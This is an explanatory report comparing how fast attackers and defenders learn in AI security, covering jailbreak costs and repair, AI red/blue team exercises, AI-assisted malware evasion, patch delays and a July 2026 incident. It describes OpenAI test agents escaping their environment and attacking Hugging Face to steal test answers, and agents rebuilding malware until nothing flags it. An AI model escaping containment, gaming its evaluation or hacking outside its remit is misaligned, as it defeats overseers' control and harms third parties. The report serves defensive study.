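The attacks in these experiments arrived one at a time, and each new rule took effect before the next attack. A public service handles many conversations at once, so a jailbreak could spread widely before the first rule against it exists. A set of 14 rules, drawn from 11 harmful episodes, also raised the rate of false refusals on harmless agent tasks from zero to 5.1%. When the system kept learning during those tasks, the judge misclassified some of them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar harmless tasks.

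### What a jailbreak costs to find

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the effort needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, they took 10 minutes to find one in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

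The ratio comes from one pair of tests and depends partly on luck. Testers could break the earlier model with a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the later one. The institute credits the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and to developers' efforts to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. Its figures can't separate the two, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from fast repair.

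Not every safeguard improved. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. On one model, its experts needed five hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute's team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The earlier test took seven hours but involved a different kind of misuse, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the safeguards had stopped improving.

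In July, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the same automated attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its estimates of what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would pay to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume the attacker makes little effort. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. By early August, someone had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks.

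*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) found that an attacker allowed repeated attempts gained nearly all of its advantage from trying again, and little from reading the model's replies. On a small model with no added defence, prompts from a fixed set succeeded for 34% of harmful requests. An attacker with ten attempts that could read every reply succeeded for 74%. An attacker that couldn't see the replies, and knew only that it had failed, still succeeded for 70 of a sample of 100 requests.

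The attacker in that study was also a small model, and it may have been bad at learning from replies. Qi and colleagues' attacker did much better with feedback. It got past Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 78% of harmful requests, with up to 60 attempts per request. A version that chose at random from the same number of collected strategies succeeded for 25%. The two versions also differed in the quality of their strategies, so feedback doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the contrast between the two studies suggests that reading the defender's replies helps an attacker only if it can work out what they mean.

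### The steps nobody times

All the repair systems begin when someone or something notices a jailbreak, and this step can go badly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Even Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, reports that developers set their own repair timetables and don't promise to act on a finding.

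According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programmes and sign an agreement to keep their findings secret, even after the jailbreak is fixed. The programmes may well speed up fixes, but they give the public little evidence of it.

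Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It set up the channel after the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak of that kind. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Some developers also learn of weaknesses from official testers such as the AI Security Institute, which found dozens in joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

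Developers disagree about how quickly a reported jailbreak can be fixed. Google argues that fixes take long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons and forms inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can now block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Results from Peng and colleagues support them on how quickly a fix can be built, but testing and releasing it for a product with a huge number of users may take longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish each model's time-to-fix, which would help settle the question.

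The formula for time in control shows why noticing jailbreaks quickly matters so much. Suppose attackers need seven hours to find each new jailbreak, defenders need 16 hours to build a fix, and noticing the jailbreak and releasing the fix take no time.

| Illustrative case | Time to find a jailbreak | Time from discovery to repair | Attackers in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated fix, noticed at once | 7 h | 16 h | 70% |
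| Manual fix, noticed at once | 7 h | 40 h | 85% |
| Automated fix, weak model | 10 min | 16 h | 99% |
| Automated fix, noticed after a week | 7 h | 184 h | 96% |
| Fix twice as fast, noticed after a week | 7 h | 176 h | 96% |

The times come from different systems, and "in control" means that at least one expert has a working jailbreak, which other attackers may not know about. But the last two rows would change little with other numbers. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for a week, halving the time it takes to build a fix achieves almost nothing. The developer would gain far more from better monitoring or from safeguards that take longer to break.

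### Where repair comes too late

Benchmarks leave out much of this. Peng and colleagues used six families of attack, Yang and colleagues ten kinds, and Le and colleagues two adaptive attackers. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found considerably fewer studies of defences than of attacks, and criticised many evaluations for relying on the attack success rate alone. The tests also reveal every success to the defender, or start from attacks that the defender has already detected. Someone who actually misuses a model has good reason not to report it, and may word the request so that the conversation looks normal.

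Even fixing jailbreaks quickly helps only if the first successful ones do limited harm. Peng and colleagues expected their approach to work best where an attacker needs a jailbroken model for a long time, or where people tend to try a jailbreak on minor matters before using it for something dangerous. In both cases the developer has time to step in. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, a fix can still block later attackers, but it comes too late to stop the one who already has the answer.

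When someone finds a jailbreak for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer can't fix the copies on other people's machines, so it makes no difference how quickly the developer learns. The people running those copies can also switch off any guardrail or cheaply train the refusals away. The AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

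This also limits what developers of closed models can achieve by blocking jailbreaks. At the end of 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A developer who blocks every jailbreak within a day can therefore keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only about that long. The institute still sees value in this delay, because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

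## What happens when AI red teams and blue teams face each other?

In a security exercise, a *red team* attacks a computer system and a *blue team* defends it. The organisers can time every step, unlike in the repair of jailbreaks. In the fairest versions, both teams start at the same moment with the same software. This makes exercises the closest thing to a controlled test of whether the faster side wins.

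In a common format called capture the flag, the organisers hide a short secret text, the flag, on each machine. The red team earns points for reading it, and the blue team for keeping the machine's services running, because otherwise the blue team could win by switching the machine off. Iannacone and Bridges (2019) note in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* that organisers can measure exactly how long a server was offline or how many records the attackers stole. A penetration test, in which an organisation hires people to break into its systems, usually ends with a list of weaknesses instead.

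### The price of a patch

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, where fully automatic systems hacked one another for the first time. The seven finalists relied on conventional program analysis, since today's language models didn't exist yet. Over about 95 rounds of at least five minutes each, their systems searched identical programs for flaws, broke into each other's copies and patched their own.

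One of the finalists, Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, explained the scoring. In each round, a team's score for each program was:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if nobody broke into the program that round and 1 if somebody did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents whose copies the team broke into. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, during which the team scored nothing for that program.

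This made quick patching risky. A team that isn't breaking into anyone earns 200 points a round for a secure program and 100 for one that an opponent is exploiting. If an opponent is already getting in, a team that installs a perfect patch loses 100 points in the offline round and gains 100 in every later round, so it breaks even after one later round. If nobody is getting in, the team loses 200 points and recovers them only if an opponent would otherwise have broken in for at least two later rounds. A patch that cuts availability to 90 also loses the team 20 points in every round that follows.

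An analysis of DARPA's raw scores, *the only winning move* (2016), estimates that a system that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place. The winner, Mayhem, earned 270,042. The estimate may be too high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones. Still, much of the teams' activity seems to have lost them about as many points as it gained.

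Mayhem itself did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data. It had built its entire lead over the imaginary idle system in the first 30 rounds, according to the round-by-round scores. Its early work clearly helped, but we can't tell from the scores whether Mayhem was faster than its rivals or better at finding flaws.

Technical strength didn't determine the ranking either. Team Shellphish reported that its system carried out more successful attacks than any other and lost control of fewer programs, yet it came third, which the team blamed on its game strategy.

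The rules also let teams see most of the network traffic, including attacks, and download their opponents' patched programs to look for mistakes. But Team Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on those programs, because opponents could fill them with code that would crash or overload analysis tools. It knew of no team that took the risk. Defenders had made their patches harder to learn from, much as Facebook did with its blocked messages.

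### A race against the clock

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems no longer attacked each other. Each team's system worked separately on real projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. The table combines results from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) with times from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a talk by Carney, the programme's manager.

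| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

In the final, each successful task cost about $152 in computing and model fees. Carney counted patches along with tasks such as proving that a flaw existed or correctly assessing a bug report, so this isn't the price of a patch alone. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later reported 25.

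The scoring put a price on delay. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), a description of one finalist's system, a valid patch earned 6 points multiplied by:

0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × time allowed)

An instant patch therefore earned 6 points and a last-minute one earned 3. With 12 hours allowed, an extra hour of checking would reduce the score by a quarter of a point. Mistakes lowered a team's score only slightly unless it made a lot of them. A team lost 6% of its points for a project if half of its submissions on that project were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong.

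The accuracy penalty dropped one team, Theori, from ahead of the eventual runner-up to third place, which paid $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were valid.

Reliability mattered more than speed or accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to systems that stopped working. The winner, Team Atlanta, kept scoring throughout the 143 hours and finished with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. The second- and third-placed teams were competitive early on, but both stalled partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams had no access to their systems once the contest began, so their engineers couldn't help. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had applied them reliably.

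They also showed that automatic tests can mislead a patching agent by passing bad patches. An agent that mistakes a bad patch for a success has no reason to try again, however fast it can iterate. They gave the same flaws to two simpler agents, one of them the coding tool Claude Code, and had experts review every patch that passed the tests. The experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of the other agent's. Some of the rejected patches hid a flaw's symptom without removing its cause, and one stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours. The two top-ranked teams did better, with 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

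### Twenty-three matches between equals

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents against live opponents in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. Each match had two teams, and each team had a red agent and a blue agent working at the same time. All four agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each blue agent had full control of its team's machine, while each red agent knew only the network address of the opposing team's machine.

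A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and 200 for keeping its services available. Because Balassone and colleagues wanted to know whether attack or defence was easier, they also counted how many of the 46 teams succeeded at each:

| Outcome | Teams | Share | p-value against initial access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial access: the red agent got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
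| The blue agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| It patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| It did both and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if attack and defence were equally likely to succeed. Defence looks clearly easier if success only requires patching one flaw. If the blue agent must also keep everything running, its advantage disappears. Under the strictest definition of success, the attackers are ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin.

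With only 46 teams, the study could easily have missed a substantial advantage for the attacker. For the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval runs from a defender's lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacker's lead of about 30. A blue agent also got credit for keeping attackers out even if the red agent never found the flaw, so not every success reflects skill.

Only three of the 23 matches were won by capturing flags. Twelve were draws, mostly because neither team captured a flag or lost any availability points. The other eight went to the team whose services had been more available. Blue agents often hurt their own team by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

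The short matches probably favoured the defence. An attacker has to find a flaw, exploit it, explore the system and then gain further privileges, and only one red agent gained full control of a machine. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that attackers had similarly little success in 20-minute matches between different models. Balassone and colleagues sometimes had to redirect their agents, so the matches weren't fully automatic.

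Giving both sides the same model and 15 minutes is the right way to compare attack with defence, but it can't show whether a faster side beats a stronger one, because neither side was faster or stronger.

### Defenders that respond in real time

Longer exercises give defenders time to react to an intruder. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 into simulated company networks. The networks were defended by either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, employs most of the researchers.

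In hour-long tests on two networks, alias2-mini and the larger Opus 4.6 did equally well as defenders. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. Guarding a single machine helped little, because the attacker found the same flaw on a neighbouring machine. When one agent controlled every machine, the attacker captured nothing, whichever model was defending. Alias2-mini also finished its first round of protective changes in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus 4.6. It had captured no flags as an attacker, so a model can be too weak to break into a network and still be able to secure it.

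The agents defended the large network perfectly by setting the firewalls to block all incoming traffic, which made every server unreachable. Only flags counted in this test, so the outage did not affect their score. Under the 2016 rules, this defence would have earned zero points.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two more realistic networks, from a company that builds exercises for armed forces and governments. The defender received a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

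| Network | Defender | Length of run | Machines the attacker took over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Hospital and government agency | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All 15, and one more outside the planned network |
| Hospital and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
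| Hospital and government agency | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the smaller model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call this ten times faster, though those rounded times imply about six. The earlier detection made no difference to the result. The smaller model never changed the administrators' passwords, left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour. Opus 4.6 changed the passwords early on, which tripled the time the attacker needed.

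Opus 4.6 still lost that network, because the attacker learned from its defensive work. Opus too had left factory passwords on the monitoring system, which recorded every command Opus ran. The attacker logged in, read the new passwords in those records and used one to take over the network.

Both defenders kept the attacker out of the hospital and government network, but for different reasons. Opus 4.6 spotted the attacker after 32 minutes and had blocked it everywhere 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying to get around the block and failed each time. The smaller model had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the network's existing protection (such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts) mostly stopped the attacker. The attacker needed about 48 hours to take over the undefended network, and in one session of about four hours there it took over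 only three machines, so reading the result as "15 to 0" may greatly overstate how much the defenders prevented.

This is some of the clearest evidence that speed alone does not decide the outcome, since the side that noticed the attack much sooner did worse. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they wrote the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 without adapting them to the smaller model.

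An automated defender can also fail because of a formatting error. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) let language models block traffic on a small network, but only by submitting reports in a fixed format that requested an approved action. The agents contained a simulated ransomware-style attack in 13 of 18 trials. In four of the five failures, the system rejected the model's report because it didn't meet the format rules. In the fifth, the agent decided to do nothing.

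### Do exercises measure improvement?

Very few exercises measure how much a side improves between rounds, and none of these gave the same model different amounts of time to revise its work. The Go experiment and Tava's contest between language models came closer because both alternated attacks with repairs, but neither involved a computer network.

The Cyber Grand Challenge had many rounds and a complete record of scores. But the organisers kept adding and retiring programs, and opponents kept changing their defences, so a system's score could rise because it had learned or because its latest tasks were easier.

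Between the AI Cyber Challenge's semifinal and its final a year later, the average time to patch fell by more than half, and the share of planted flaws that teams patched rose from 25% to 68%. The teams had spent that year revising their systems, but only the best seven of 42 teams remained, they had newer language models, and the flaws were in different software. The rules had also become more favorable to systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from learning from failure.

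The results of the 2016 and 2025 contests can't show how much an extra practice round would have helped, because every finalist had the same opportunity to practise. In 2016 DARPA connected a practice opponent to each team's system at unannounced times, usually for about 30 minutes. Team Shellphish found these sessions very useful for fixing faults, but too short to reveal how a system would cope with a full contest. Several systems showed signs of overload in the final. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes three unscored practice rounds for the 2025 finalists. Three of the seven finalists still had severe stability problems.

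A better test would need only small changes to the 23 matches. The organisers could repeat each match with the same model on both sides, letting one team keep notes from earlier matches and making the other start afresh. They could also give one team twice as long to revise between matches. Changing the 30-minute head start would have been a simple way to test speed in the live-defender study, particularly since Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues considered the head start critical to Opus 4.6's successful defence.

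### What the exercises leave out

The largest omission from both contests is the time it takes to install a patch, which can be days or months elsewhere. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a patch took effect two rounds after a team submitted it, which could be as little as ten minutes. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams earned points for a patch without anyone having to install it.

Most exercise software is also easier to repair than the software many organisations use. The 2016 programs ran on an operating system built for the contest, with seven basic functions and no way to store files. The 2025 projects were real, but each came with source code and tools for testing it. Balassone and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to old systems, where a patch may not exist or may break something that nobody knows how to fix.

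Exercises also largely leave out the laws that defenders must follow and criminals can ignore. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with deadlines at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. In *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, who works at Alias Robotics, predicts that this schedule may be too slow for attacks that run at machine speed. Other rules restrict sending sensitive network data to outside companies, which may prevent a hospital or power company from using the strongest model.

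Finally, a real attacker can switch targets. An exercise fixes the target in advance, so an attacker that can't get in loses. In the live-defender study, blocked attackers began attacking the platform running the exercise and the defender's own machine, until the researchers forbade it. A criminal blocked by one company could move on to another with weaker defences, having lost only the time spent on the first.

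## Who is learning faster in real conflicts?

In real conflicts, unlike exercises, nobody controls the conditions, and spies and criminals don't publish their timings. The clearest public case of attackers using AI to learn from failure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people the company caught misusing its Claude models.

### Rebuilding malware until nothing flags it

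One of those cases is an espionage group that Anthropic links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and makers of military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two manufacturers of drone parts.

Groups like this have long built their own malicious software, or malware, and used it until defenders learned to recognise it. Security companies then sent out a signature, a description that lets protective software spot that malware, and the group had to build something new, which took time and skilled work.

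This group handed much of that work to AI agents. Some agents checked whether security products were detecting the malware in use. If one was, agents altered and rebuilt the malware until nothing flagged it. The group's human members stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

In the adversarial cycle, the checking shortens the Defense phase and the rebuilding shortens the Mutate phase. Some of the group's programs also slowed its opponents down by blocking security updates on the victim's machine, so a new signature might never take effect there.

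Anthropic writes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders". New detections used to slow attackers down, but now, "at least in theory", capable attackers can get past them faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. The qualifier matters because Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took, or how long a new version lasted before security companies caught it.

Anthropic's warning also applies only to defences that rely on "static detections alone". A rebuilt program may look new, but it still has to do what the group wants, such as collect passwords, and defenders can watch for that behaviour. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, advises defenders to switch to watching for behaviour because attackers replace their tools and servers so quickly.

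This is a company's account of misuse on its own platform, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and it cautions that they aren't typical. It also knew more about what the group asked Claude to do than about how well the malware worked on victims' machines. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation. Defenders can thus also fight such a loop by cutting off the AI service behind it, much as Microsoft went after the spammers' banks, although a group may find another model more easily than a pill seller finds another bank.

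Other groups in the report also used AI to reuse what they had learned. A Chinese-speaking group kept records between sessions, and its agents consulted a growing collection of earlier findings as they looked for flaws in network equipment. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A Russian-speaking criminal found one method that worked and repeated it, with small adjustments, against about 30 AI companies in four days. In Yin and colleagues' model of failure, people make progress by reusing what works. But reuse didn't get the criminal what he most wanted, access to an unreleased Claude model, though he tried more than a dozen routes.

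### How fast each side moves

Figures for the wider contest come mostly from companies that sell security products or services, and each sees only part of what happens. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 software flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of the year. CrowdStrike (2026) measured how quickly criminals spread after breaking in. On the defenders' side, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied for an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon. The news site CyberScoop reported Verizon's own figures for patching at more than 13,000 organisations.

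| What the clock measures | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch release to first attack, mean | −7 days (2025) | | Kutscher |
| Publication of a flaw to first known attack, median | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) | Garrity |
| First entry to spread within the network, average | 29 minutes (2025) | | CrowdStrike |
| First entry to hand-over to a second criminal group, median | 22 seconds (2025) | Over 8 hours (2022) | Kutscher |
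| Break-in to discovery, median | 14 days (2025) | 11 days (2024) | Kutscher |
| Detection of a flaw to full patching, median | 43 days (2025) | 32 days (2024) | CyberScoop |
| Known exploited flaws still open after 28 days | 35% (2025) | 27% (2024) | Abbasi |

The first figure is negative because attackers often use a flaw before its maker has released a patch. Garrity's median of 80 days is compatible with it because the two studies cover different flaws and count from different events. A mean can also be negative when attackers exploit some flaws very early, even if they take months to exploit most of the others.

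Garrity's figures don't show a general rush to exploit new flaws. The share that attackers had exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in comparable periods of the two previous years. The drop in the median therefore probably comes from flaws that were first exploited after the first month.

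In its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), CrowdStrike found that when someone had published working code to demonstrate a flaw, 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. That is a share of the attacks CrowdStrike observed, not of the flaws with published code. Attackers never exploit most flaws.

For a typical organisation, though, small changes in the attackers' speed now make little difference. Suppose a patch and demonstration code for a flaw come out on the same day, attackers start using the flaw two days later, and the organisation finishes patching on day 43. It is exposed for 41 days. If attackers start after one day instead, it is exposed for 42. If the organisation patches within three days, its exposure falls to one or two days, depending on when the attacks start.

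The US government is trying to get its own agencies to that speed. In June CISA (2026), its cybersecurity agency, ordered them to rank flaws by four criteria, including whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, CyberScoop reported. They must also check whether someone has already broken in, since even a three-day patch may come too late. The order gave them 180 days, until early December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, so it's too soon for results.

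It is harder to find out how long defenders take to deploy a new detection. Among the few published figures are those from Ming and colleagues, who timed repairs to a language model guardrail at Sangfor. The repairs took 16 or 24 hours before release. Defenders can deploy a detection faster than a patch because it doesn't change the program it protects. But someone has to notice the attack first, and the median intruder in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for two weeks. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

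None of these times measures learning, because a criminal who spreads through a network in 29 minutes may be using the same routine as last year. The 22-second hand-over reflects better organisation, since criminals who specialise in breaking in now often install the next group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI.

### Why patches wait

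In DARPA's 2025 contest, AI systems took an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw. The organisations Verizon studied took 43 days, 11 days longer than the year before. Organisations have to install each patch on their own machines, alongside software its author has never seen, while nobody had to install the contest's patches.

Abbasi says the delay arises because people have to decide which flaws matter, wait for a *change window* (an agreed time for altering a running system) and get approval. Writing patches faster doesn't shorten any of these steps. Verizon suggested the data may show a "speed of light", or upper limit on speed, for repairs that depend on people.

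Defenders in the Qualys data had more work to do, but their median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at 9 days. That figure is lower than Verizon's because it measures something different. Qualys counts every machine with a known exploited flaw as a separate case, and the number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. By subtraction, defenders closed about nine times as many cases within 28 days as they had at the start, but the backlog was six times as large. Some of this growth may only reflect more machines in the data.

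Defenders can also patch before attacks begin. In 2025 they closed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw as exploited, 30% more than in 2024. But the share of cases closed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%, because the total number of cases grew by 78%.

AI adds to the queue by finding more flaws. An Anthropic project reported 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published entries in the public catalogue of flaws. Some of the others may be wrong or trivial, and many are probably waiting for someone to check or fix them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because reports of flaws multiply while the capacity to deal with them stays flat. Some programmes that accept such reports have had to close.

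Abbasi proposes letting software install well-tested fixes without waiting for people. Qualys sells products of this kind, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A hasty update can also do damage. Still, Qualys's data are reasonable evidence that hiring more people to do the same steps won't close the gap.

### 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents had been running on its models (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently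 to steal the answers to the test.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Most of the agents' attempts failed. In its fuller account, which skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces at length, Hugging Face describes familiar weaknesses that a capable person could also have found. The agents tried many more paths than a person would have. When the company's systems blocked one channel, the agents switched to another, and they kept returning to earlier leads. A few attempts eventually combined into a route through several separate systems.

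Persistence can achieve a lot without any learning. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 100 tries have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and 6,280 tries have a 99.8% chance. In the real attack, the agents needed several successes in the right order. But the arithmetic shows why a high failure rate doesn't reassure a defender when failing takes little effort and doesn't get the attacker thrown out.

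The agents were also building on what they found. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, an analysis by a security company, says that each successful step gave them more information and access for the next one. Their working environments were short-lived and started from scratch each time, but the agents rebuilt their tools and carried on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part and that they recruited some of the group for "sacrificial" experiments, including agents whose runs were nearly over. Those experiments only make sense if the other agents could use the results, so the agents weren't all just repeating the same mistake.

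Hugging Face also used AI: language models sorted its security alerts and helped flag the break-in. But the company says the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure and moved between its systems over a weekend. It later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the delay was partly due to the time it took to get a person's attention.

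The company's analysts also used language models to reconstruct the attack, because 17,600 actions were too many to review by hand. They said that finishing in hours instead of days let them match the attacker's speed. But they were describing the speed of their investigation, and by the time they finished it, the agents had already reached five datasets that seem to have held test solutions.

Even the investigation started slowly. According to Forlini, Anthropic's models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator's questions about an attack from an attacker's. The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model they could run themselves. OpenAI had loosened the attacking agents' restrictions for the test, so they didn't have this problem.

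It's unclear how much of the agents' success came from iterating faster, because they also ran on very capable models, one of them more advanced than anything OpenAI had released, and they found a previously unknown flaw on their way out of the test environment. Nobody has repeated the attack with a weaker model making just as many attempts, or with the same models limited to a few hundred.

### "Machine speed is a lie"

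Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks the story that AI has suddenly sped up attackers is mostly marketing. He makes his case in *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his own site, MalwareTech, in September 2026.

Hutchins argues that automated attacks are old. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 the number of machines infected by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Ordinary code like this runs far faster than a language model, which he calls one of the slowest forms of automation. The WannaCry worm could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

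Criminals still do much of the work by hand when they break into a company, move through its network and hold its data to ransom. Hutchins believes a simple script could handle most of those steps, and suspects criminals haven't written one because they already succeed often enough. When they want better tools, they can rent them from other criminals for less than it costs to build and maintain their own with AI.

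Hutchins accepts that attackers are getting faster but doubts that AI is the reason. He points out that the average time attackers take to spread after entering a network, as measured by CrowdStrike, was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He also cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had Anthropic's Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins puts the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, and thinks a criminal could hire several people for that.

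Hutchins's main complaint is about how defenders use their time. If attackers need 29 minutes to spread, the organisation has 29 minutes from the first alert to contain them. An AI system that reads the alert in a millisecond doesn't help if removing the intruder then takes 30 minutes, and in many companies it takes days. He would rather automatically disconnect the machine and lock the stolen password, then investigate. Better still, he would store passwords where an intruder can't reach them and stop most office computers from connecting to each other, and none of these measures needs AI.

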